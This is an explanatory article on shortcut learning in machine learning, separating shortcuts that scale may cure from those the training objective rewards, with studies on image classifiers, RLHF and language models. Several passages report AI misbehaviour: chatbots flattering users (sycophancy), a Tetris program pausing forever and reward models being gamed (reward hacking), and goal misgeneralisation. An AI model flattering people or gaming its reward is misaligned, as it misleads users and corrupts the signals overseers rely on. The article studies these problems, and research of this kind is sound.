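# Incidental shortcuts and rewarded shortcuts in machine learning: which does scale cure?

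## What are shortcuts, and how do models come to learn them?

A shortcut is a rule that scores well in training but is not the rule the designers intended. An image classifier may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass was enough to identify them. A chatbot may praise a bad essay because it was trained on ratings from people who tended to prefer praise.

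The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) put photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The team's controlled test is better evidence, because the cow results cover only a few photographs and don't show which pixels the service relied on. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those ten places and 41% of pictures from nine other places in the same region, where much the same species lived. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%. Background was therefore probably a large part of the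 problem but not all of it, since the error rate on cropped pictures still more than doubled at new places.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions. They then asked again, adding that the user had written or liked the text. The comments became more positive, though the text had not changed. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, still found excessive praise in 12% to 32% of answers from four newer chatbots. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, praised excessively in 42% of its answers to moral questions and 0.3% of its answers to chemistry questions. Human raters only tend to prefer praise. In the three collections of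 human ratings that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the margin varied between collections.

### Only the score counts

A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve one quantity, the training objective. For a classifier, that quantity is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This is called a loss, and lower is better. If the correct label is "cow" and the network gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

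Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The computer takes a batch of examples and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

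Designers can influence what a model learns through the data, the labels, the loss and the design of the network. Once these are set, training changes each weight only according to its effect on the loss, regardless of what the designers intended. If responding to green texture raises the probability of "cow" on photographs of cows, the update strengthens that response, just as it would strengthen a response to horns and hooves.

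### Core features, spurious features and distribution shift

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the phenomenon its common name and argued that many apparently separate failures were instances of it. In their simplest example, a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A simple network learned location instead of shape, which people use, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

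Shape here is the core feature, the one the designers want the model to use. Location is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Moving the shapes is a distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Without such a shift the problem can stay hidden, because a test set from the same source as the training set contains the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases.

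They also counted reward hacking as shortcut learning, meaning cases where a system gets a high score from a flawed reward without doing the intended task. Their example is a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. This stretches their own definition, which says a shortcut is a rule that passes tests on familiar data and fails after a shift. The flattering chatbot fails without any shift, since it gives the bad essay undeserved praise in the same conversations that earn it a high rating. This is why the definition at the start is looser and requires only that the rule score well and not be the intended one.

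### Why the easier feature often comes first

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that networks do not always settle on the most reliable feature available. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. A rival feature was correct only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, and networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. In images, the number of pixels an object covered had a similar effect. This may partly explain why networks can rely more on the background, which fills most of a photograph, than on the animal in it.

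The loss partly explains how models come to learn shortcuts. In a two-way classification, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label. An untrained network starts near *p* = 0.5. Suppose the grass detector forms quickly and brings *p* to 0.99 on every cow in a meadow. Each of those photographs then pushes a fiftieth as hard as it did at first, and most of the remaining push comes from the few cows standing somewhere else. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises earlier theory on this effect, known as gradient starvation, in which a strong feature dampens the network's response to a weaker one.

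LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so the network must combine them to work it out. A third input matches the label in most examples. The network's response to this third input grows exponentially fast. Learning then slows because the network already classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, and the true rule stays suppressed. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and zero where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. In preliminary simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the true rule, although it did not forget the shortcut.

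A second account treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model an idealised learner that picks whichever rule minimises

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* the number of training examples, and *D* the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Say the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example. The shortcut then wins below 10,000 examples and the core rule wins above. Real networks, trained on coloured handwritten digits, switched between features in the order the theory predicts. The same formula has a less welcome consequence. With still more data, the learner can afford complicated cues that are peculiar to the places the data came from, and these may fail anywhere else.

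Models do not always rely on the easier feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two common update rules on one artificial task. It found that models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the core one. It is also somewhat unclear what makes a feature "easy". Language models pick up patterns in pairs of adjacent words early in training, and networks in general tend to learn simple statistics before complex ones. But *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that occur unusually often, and that simple patterns just happen to be the frequent ones.

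### Three kinds of training

The training described so far is labelled classification, in which people attach a label to each example and the objective rewards the model for giving that label a high probability.

Next-word prediction doesn't require anyone to write labels. The model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The token that actually followed serves as the label. The loss is the same logarithm as before, and it measures how well the model imitates its source, whether or not the source is right or helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

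In reward-based training, a language model writes its own response instead of learning to reproduce an example answer. Something scores the response, and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company's rewards are meant to measure.

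The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues, who used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the more obedient InstructGPT, set out three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them, here for 33,000 prompts. The developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number *r*. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so a wider gap in score means a more confident prediction.
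3. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting too far from where it stood before this step.

No human labels the answers in the third step. The reward model scores them instead, and its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The reward model stands in for the rankings, which stand in for quality.

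For some tasks a program can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but takes the score from a function that checks the answer. To train a model for mathematical and coding problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared final answers with known solutions and ran code against prepared test cases. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models had fallen to reward hacking in large training runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts a learned judge with a program. A confident tone cannot sway a program, but the program's score is still a proxy. A unit test, which runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, does not check the code on any other inputs. A check on the final answer also gives sound reasoning and a lucky guess the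 same reward, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

### Scale, capability and optimization pressure

Discussions of whether shortcuts go away with progress often conflate scale, capability and optimization pressure. Scale is the size of the model and the amount of training data and compute. Capability is how well a system can carry out tasks, however it gained that ability. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes behaviour toward higher scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe reward hacking as appearing "as models scale and optimization intensifies", which leaves open how much each contributes.

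A model's capability and the pressure on it to score well can change independently. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Only the smaller model had been under pressure to please raters. Capability can also change alone. Putting a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt made its answers more competitive without changing its weights. In best-of-*N* sampling, which Sharma and colleagues used, the model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger *N* increases the pressure without changing the model.

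Scale can mean a larger model or more data, and the two can affect shortcut learning differently. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on the shortcut when the dataset stayed fixed, whereas in the theory of Marty and colleagues, more data can make a learner abandon a shortcut. A result about "bigger models" therefore needs to be checked for whether the model, the dataset or both grew.

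The cow error looks like an incidental shortcut, one that a model would drop if it fit the same objective and data source perfectly. The undeserved praise looks like a rewarded shortcut, one that a perfectly fitted model would keep because it scores higher than the intended behaviour. Do incidental shortcuts fade as models gain size, data and compute? Do rewarded shortcuts persist, or even become more effective, as models grow more capable?

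## How can you tell whether the objective rewards a shortcut?

A shortcut is rewarded if a model that fit the training objective perfectly, with unlimited data from the same source, would still use it. Otherwise, it is incidental. Nobody can train such a model, but you can often work out what it would do. A classifier that fits the usual loss perfectly gives each label the probability it has among inputs with the same features in the training source. Statisticians call this classifier the Bayes-optimal predictor.

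Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, separate tasks in which the Bayes-optimal predictor uses the shortcut from tasks in which it doesn't, and ask why ordinary training leads models to use the shortcut even in the second group. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies a similar idealisation to AI systems in general. It argues that one error would remain even with no limits on data, model or computing power, because the objective never fully captures what the developer wants.

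The words "same source" matter as much as "perfectly". The source is the process that produced the training examples, including the people or instruments that supplied the labels. If the training pictures came from ten camera traps, another ten years of pictures from those traps would have the same source. Pictures from a hundred new places would have a different source, which can change whether the objective rewards a shortcut.

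### Four cases with two features

Suppose a model must sort inputs into two equally common classes using only a core feature and a shortcut. Each feature indicates one of the classes, and its accuracy is the same for both classes.

| Situation | What a perfect fit does | What repairs the error |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature right 100% of the time, shortcut 95% | Ignores the shortcut | A closer fit to the same objective |
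| Both right 100% of the time | Could use either | Examples on which the two disagree |
| Core feature right 90% of the time, shortcut 95%, with independent errors | Follows the shortcut when they disagree | Inputs that carry the missing information |
| The label or rating itself favours the wrong behaviour | Produces the wrong behaviour | A different label, rating or reward |

In the first row, a model that used only the shortcut could get its average loss no lower than about 0.20, by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95. A model that used the core feature could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the shortcut could not improve on that. The cow on the beach is probably an example of this case, because people can usually see the cow and label it as a cow, whatever it is standing on.

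A shortcut is undetermined when it is right every time, just as the intended rule is. Even unlimited data from the same source can't separate the two. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, because getting the coin then earned more reward than going right.

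Breaking a tie does not always work so quickly. The same team trained agents in a maze game where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Worked examples in a prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted the language model Gopher with ten dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" The rule "ask at least one question before answering" fits all ten dialogues as well as the intended rule does.

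In the third row, the errors are independent given the label, so the chance that the shortcut is right and the core feature wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The chance of the reverse is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The features therefore disagree on 0.140 of all inputs, and the shortcut is right in 0.095/0.140 of those, or about 68%, so even a perfect learner follows the shortcut when they disagree. The core feature affects only the learner's confidence, which is about 99% when the features agree and 68% when they don't.

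The best possible loss is about 0.33 with the core feature alone and 0.12 with both, so a model that dropped the shortcut would score worse. The objective can reward a shortcut even when it is less reliable than the core feature. If the two features' reliabilities were swapped, a perfect learner would follow the core feature but still cut its confidence from 95% to 68% whenever the shortcut disagreed.

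A correlation can pass the test for a rewarded shortcut even if it looks like an accident of the dataset. Every label may be correct, and the correlation may be as arbitrary as the one between cows and grass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the doctors knew things that the photograph does not show, the best predictor on the training data has to use the ink. But the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark.

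Better inputs fix this kind of error. If the core feature were right 99% of the time, the shortcut would be right in only 16% of the cases where the two disagree. If the core feature were always right, a perfect learner would drop the shortcut. For the skin lesions, better inputs would mean giving the model whatever the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show.

Undeserved praise is different because the model may already have all the information it needs. Suppose raters give a frank verdict on a bad essay 6 out of 10 on average, and give praise 7. A model that maximises the expected rating will praise the essay, even if it can clearly detect the flaws. A million more ratings from the same people would only make the estimates of those two averages more precise. Giving the raters a copy of the essay with its flaws marked might help, but only because it would change their ratings, which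 are the target. A model trained to imitate text that repeats a popular misconception has much the same problem.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises this by splitting a reward into a true component, which reflects whether an answer is acceptable, and a spurious one. Optimising the total can shift a model towards answers that score well only on the spurious component. In the paper's two-point example, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which objective they mean, because a flaw can be incidental to the raters' judgments but still be rewarded by a reward model that learned those judgments badly.

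Colored MNIST, a well-known artificial dataset, shows that missing information and a bad target can be hard to tell apart. To build it, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) labelled handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured the images red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80% of one training group and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A model given only greyscale images scored about 73% on both.

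The flipped labels might be correct, just as a biopsy result can be correct even though the look of a scan predicts it only three times in four. In that case, the colour supplies real information that the digit lacks, and a better input could replace the colour. If the flipped labels are mistakes, the colour helps the model predict those mistakes, and somebody has to correct the labels. The numbers are the same in both cases. *Invariant Risk Minimization* instead changed the objective, adding a penalty for features whose relation to the label varied between the two training groups. This lowered training accuracy to 70.8% but raised test accuracy to 66.9%.

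### What the shortcut adds to the core feature

Conditional independence states the first and third rows of the table more generally. Write *Y* for the label, *C* for the core feature and *S* for the shortcut. The label is independent of the shortcut given the core feature if

P(*Y* | *C*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *C*)

or in words, if someone who already knows the core feature learns nothing more about the label from the shortcut. When this holds in the training source, a perfect learner has no use for the shortcut. In the tied case it holds both ways round, since each feature makes the other redundant.

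This differs from the independence used in the 68% calculation, where the two features were independent given the label. Under that condition, the shortcut can still be useful, because each feature's evidence about the label counts in full.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use conditional independence to sort whole datasets. They call a feature invariant if its relation to the label stays the same across settings. A dataset's invariant features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. Otherwise they are partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues think the invariant features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people. A rare exception is a photograph so blurred that the labellers relied on the background. A collection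 of wildlife pictures could therefore contain mostly incidental shortcuts and a few rewarded ones.

A core feature can be fully informative and still make errors. Suppose it matches the label 90% of the time and the mismatches are pure label noise. Suppose also that the shortcut is an imperfect copy of the core feature, matching it 95% of the time regardless of the label. The shortcut is then right 86% of the time but adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. So to tell whether the objective rewards a shortcut, one has to know whether the shortcut helps predict the core feature's errors, not just whether the core feature makes them. A shortcut that is more accurate than the core feature always helps predict its errors.

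In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Ahuja and colleagues compare two versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks, so a perfect learner would use it. In the other, the experimenters selected digits and colours to match in most training images, but a perfect learner would ignore colour because the digit alone contains everything the image can reveal about the label. Ordinary training fails on both, so a model's failure after a shift is weak evidence about whether its objective rewarded the shortcut.

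### Evidence from real models

With artificial data, researchers can calculate the perfect fit and compare a network with it, as Hermann and colleagues did. They also found that standard vision networks relied on non-core features in naturalistic images more than the statistics justified. The evidence is less direct for most real datasets.

The origin of the labels is often the best clue. If people labelled the pictures by looking at them, the core feature probably contains nearly everything needed to predict the label. If the labels came from another source, such as a biopsy or a physical examination, the core feature may lack information that a shortcut can supply.

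Developers can also train a second model on inputs without the shortcut and compare the two models on fresh data from the original source. If the second model does as well, the shortcut was probably redundant. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the second model may have learned the core feature badly.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest a third kind of evidence, which is whether models trained in the same way share the same defect. If the best predictor must use a shortcut, they should. If many rules fit about equally well, arbitrary details of training will determine which one a model learns. The team retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The retrained models did about equally well on ordinary test data but often behaved differently under stress tests. Agreement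 between retrained models is weaker evidence than disagreement. The CoinRun agents made the same mistake across several random seeds although their objective did not favor it, presumably because something else in the training setup made "go right" easier to learn.

None of these checks can expose a bad label, because they all treat the label as correct. To find one, somebody has to compare the labels or ratings with an independent judgment of what the designers wanted.

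### Other ways to draw the line

Writers disagree about what counts as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to carry information in training that the core feature lacks, which covers the ink marks but not the cow example. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended rule and agrees with it on the whole training domain. This definition covers the CoinRun agent if "go right" is the shorter rule, but it doesn't cover the cow example or the ink marks.

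*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition of a spurious correlation. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused harm. All four objections could apply to the metal token that helped an X-ray model recognise the hospital. A perfect learner would still use the token if knowing the hospital helped it predict pneumonia better than the rest of the scan alone.

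AI safety researchers usually ask whether the feedback was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can happen at once. This division agrees with the perfect-fit test on flattery, but not on the ink marks. If every diagnosis in the training data was correct, the classifier's error looks like misgeneralisation, even though a classifier that fit the objective perfectly would make the same error.

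Another distinction is between what a system can do and what it aims at. In the essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan imagines a military drone trained on data in which every soldier wore a hat and no civilian did. The drone learns to shoot people in hats, and kills a child who is wearing one. Brennan counts this as misalignment rather than incapability because the drone is able to hit its target but has learned the wrong one. Brennan puts sycophancy and made-up answers in the same category. A commenter objects that any departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary bugs, might then count as misalignment.

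Brennan is right that better aim would not save the child. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a more accurate model of the world can make a planning system with a biased goal pursue that goal more competently. But shortcuts within the category can need different remedies. The hat rule is an undetermined shortcut, so adding a few bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats to the data would make it score worse under the same objective, whereas adding more essays of the same kind, rated by the same people, would not make flattery score worse.

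Researchers at Anthropic sort errors another way, into systematic errors and incoherent ones that follow no consistent aim. They found that incoherent errors make up a growing share of failures as tasks get harder and models reason for longer. This division cannot replace the perfect-fit test, because shortcuts are systematic errors whether or not the objective rewards them.

### Is every learned feature rewarded?

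One might object that there is no real distinction between incidental and rewarded shortcuts. If a network learned to detect grass, it did so because that lowered the loss, so training rewarded detecting grass.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a simplified cow problem in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly and the shortcut does so with probability *p*. At the start of training, every example has about the same effect on the weights. Examples that fit the shortcut raise its weight and the others lower it, so the net effect is proportional to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.95, that is 0.9, compared with 1 for the core feature when both signals are equally strong. The first steps of training therefore reward the shortcut almost as much as the core feature.

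The perfect-fit test instead concerns reward at the optimum, meaning whether keeping the shortcut still lowers the loss once a model has made full use of the core feature. In the third row of the table, the shortcut still lowers the loss by about 0.2, however long training goes on. In the stripped-down cow problem, the possible reduction in loss shrinks towards zero. The objection overlooks this difference, which determines whether a better fit would eventually remove the error.

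"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature fades only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving the influence means squaring the training time. If the influence falls to a certain level after 1,000 steps, it takes about a million steps to reach half that level and about a trillion to reach a quarter.

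In the small problem, under the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, the shortcut's weight settles at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or about 1.5 when *p* = 0.95, while the core feature's weight keeps growing, roughly as ln *t*. At any finite level of confidence, a little reliance on the shortcut still lowers the loss. So, strictly speaking, the objection holds for any model of this kind that anyone could train, and it fails only in the limit.

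This leftover reliance may be harmless. In a very similar example, Ahuja and colleagues point out that every classifier that gives the core feature more weight than the shortcut makes no errors in training. But if the shortcut signal is much stronger after deployment than it ever was in training, it can still change the answer. Even a perfect fit determines how a model behaves only on inputs that the training source can produce.

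Limited data causes a separate problem, because a tiny training loss doesn't prove that a model is close to a perfect fit to the source. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a core feature that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and had ten times the amplitude, and 298 noise features. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around one billionth, but its accuracy fell below 40% when they reversed the shortcut. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

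Their theorem about this failure requires the number of input features to be large compared with the number of exceptions to the shortcut. If the features stay fixed while the data grows, that condition eventually fails, which is at least consistent with calling the shortcut incidental. They also designed losses that discourage a model from becoming far more confident on some examples than on others. These losses reduced shortcut reliance on several image and language tasks without anyone marking the shortcut in the training data. The more common fix is to rebalance the data until the shortcut stops predicting the label, but *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that this often requires knowing in advance which shift to expect.

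Fresh data does not always solve the problem either. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the network sees new examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising exceptions, but it still learns the shortcut. The proof does assume, though, that exceptions become rarer as the inputs gain dimensions, which brings the task closer to a tie between the shortcut and the intended rule.

The test is hardest to apply when a system's own actions determine its data. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grew back more slowly as fewer remained. The agent first learned to chop as fast as it could, and usually destroyed the whole forest. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. Doing so had always earned more reward under the objective, and more training corrected the error. In another version, trees could not grow back once all were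 gone. The agent still cut down every tree, and further training could not then have given it the experience it needed to learn restraint.

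## Does scale remove incidental shortcuts?

Scale can remove an incidental shortcut only if some examples in the training data contradict it. These examples may be so rare that getting them right barely lowers the loss. Scale helps if it lets a model learn a general rule from those few examples, whereas a weaker model would ignore them or memorise them one at a time.

### A few hundred exceptions

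*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied this with language models that are tiny by today's standards. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. When the two sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second, as "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words. A test set called HANS exposes models that do this by including pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first does not imply the second.

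MNLI itself contains 727 exceptions of this kind, fewer than one pair in 500. By the four-case test, word overlap is probably an incidental shortcut, because people labelled the pairs by reading them and a perfect fit would have to get the exceptions right. But the exceptions hardly affect the objective, since giving the correct label a probability of only 1% on all 727 would add less than 0.01 to a model's average loss.

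Scale improved accuracy on HANS. A network called BERT, trained on MNLI from scratch, scored 49.9%, about what guessing would achieve. When first pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of general text, the same network scored 62.5%, and a version three times as large scored 71.4%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% at the smaller size and 77.1% at the larger. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions rose much less across these four pre-trained models, from 84.5% to 89.1%.

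Tu and colleagues tested whether general text had taught the models grammar that they could apply to any sentence, even without exceptions in MNLI. They removed pairs in which the first sentence did not imply the second, starting with those that shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did about as badly on HANS as models without any pre-training. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The largest RoBERTa held up slightly better than the others, so scale may reduce the number of exceptions a model needs, but it did not remove the need. Because the removed pairs included many more than the 727 with complete overlap, the experiment doesn't show that those 727 alone explain why pre-trained models did better on HANS.

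The second task was to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever both questions contain the same words. This works for "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", but fails for "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The training set, QQP, has 364,000 pairs, of which only 247 are exceptions to the shortcut. On PAWS, a test made of such exceptions, scale helped little. The smallest pre-trained BERT got 36.1% right and the largest RoBERTa got 39.5%, while BERT without pre-training got 40.6%.

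Results on the two tests probably differ because the exceptions in PAWS are harder to learn from. Models trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and only approached 90% after nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are about twice as long and have a more complex structure. So a few hundred exceptions may be plenty to overcome one shortcut but far too few for another, even with the same models and datasets of similar size.

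### Hummingbirds without the hummingbird

In image classification, the exceptions may be missing altogether. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found 322 features in it that could trigger a class label by themselves. For example, about 15% of the hummingbird photographs clearly show a bird feeder, and several classifiers labelled a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

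They then built a test of 7,500 images that show such a feature without the object, with 75 images for each of 100 features. For each class, they scored how well a model separates these images from pictures of the object, with 1 as a perfect score. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that the model gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder without one.

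ConvNeXt-L, a large network, scored 0.803 on average when trained only on the 1,000 classes. Training the same architecture first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised the score to 0.910. The same change raised the score of ViT-B, a smaller network of a different design, from 0.850 to 0.917. Model size stayed the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came from the data.

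The extra classes in the bigger ImageNet probably helped more than the extra images. It has a class for bird feeders, as well as for flags and eucalyptus, which had been shortcuts to "flagpole" and "koala". A photograph of an empty feeder has no correct label among the original 1,000 classes, so it rarely gets into the training set, and a model sees almost nothing that contradicts the shortcut. When feeders have their own class, "bird feeder" becomes a competing label. Models trained on much larger collections of web images, including one of about two billion, did no better than those trained on the 21,000 classes. Flagpoles and bookshops remained a problem even with the extra classes.

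The test somewhat favours networks that make different mistakes from the four classifiers used to select its images, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept an image only if at least two of the four got it wrong. This makes comparisons between architectures less reliable, but it matters less when comparing one architecture with and without the extra classes.

### Two tests of CLIP that seem to disagree

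CLIP models learn from images paired with captions instead of from a fixed list of classes. To classify an image, they compare it with the text of each class name and pick the closest match. Two 2025 studies tested whether larger CLIP models depend less on shortcuts and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong class. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal representation into thousands of simpler components, and looked for components that influenced a match much more than usual. They found over 220 failures. Some came from spurious visual correlations, and others from ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", or writing in the picture. Their test also includes 50 shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues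 had found, and uses a similar separation score. Larger CLIP models consistently scored better, but even the largest made these mistakes.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. They then hid one group of image regions at a time to see which groups had supported CLIP's answer. They attributed a wrong answer to the background if it depended mainly on regions outside the object.

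Three of the 18 models were trained on the same two-billion-image dataset, so comparing them best isolates the effect of model size. The table's last column multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors that the background caused.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Correct on new backgrounds | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
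| ViT-L | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-H | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |

The largest of the three models made slightly fewer errors overall than the smaller ones, but about as many background-driven errors. When the object was also shrunk within the picture, background-driven errors fell slightly, from about 25 per 100 images for the smallest model to 22 for the largest.

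The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether a misleading cue can trigger a label when the object is absent, and scored the model on whether it ranks real examples higher. A larger model can do better on this test just by giving real examples higher scores. Agarwal and colleagues examined why a model fails when the object is clearly visible. Most of those failures were unrelated to the background, and were often confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs.

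Some of the apparent benefit of size in the first study could come from finer image detail. CLIP models cut each picture into square patches, and the larger models that Dreyer and colleagues tested generally used smaller patches. In one comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, halving the patch width reduced the share of background-driven errors from 23.6% to 14.2% without a larger type of network, although a similar comparison between two of OpenAI's models showed no such drop.

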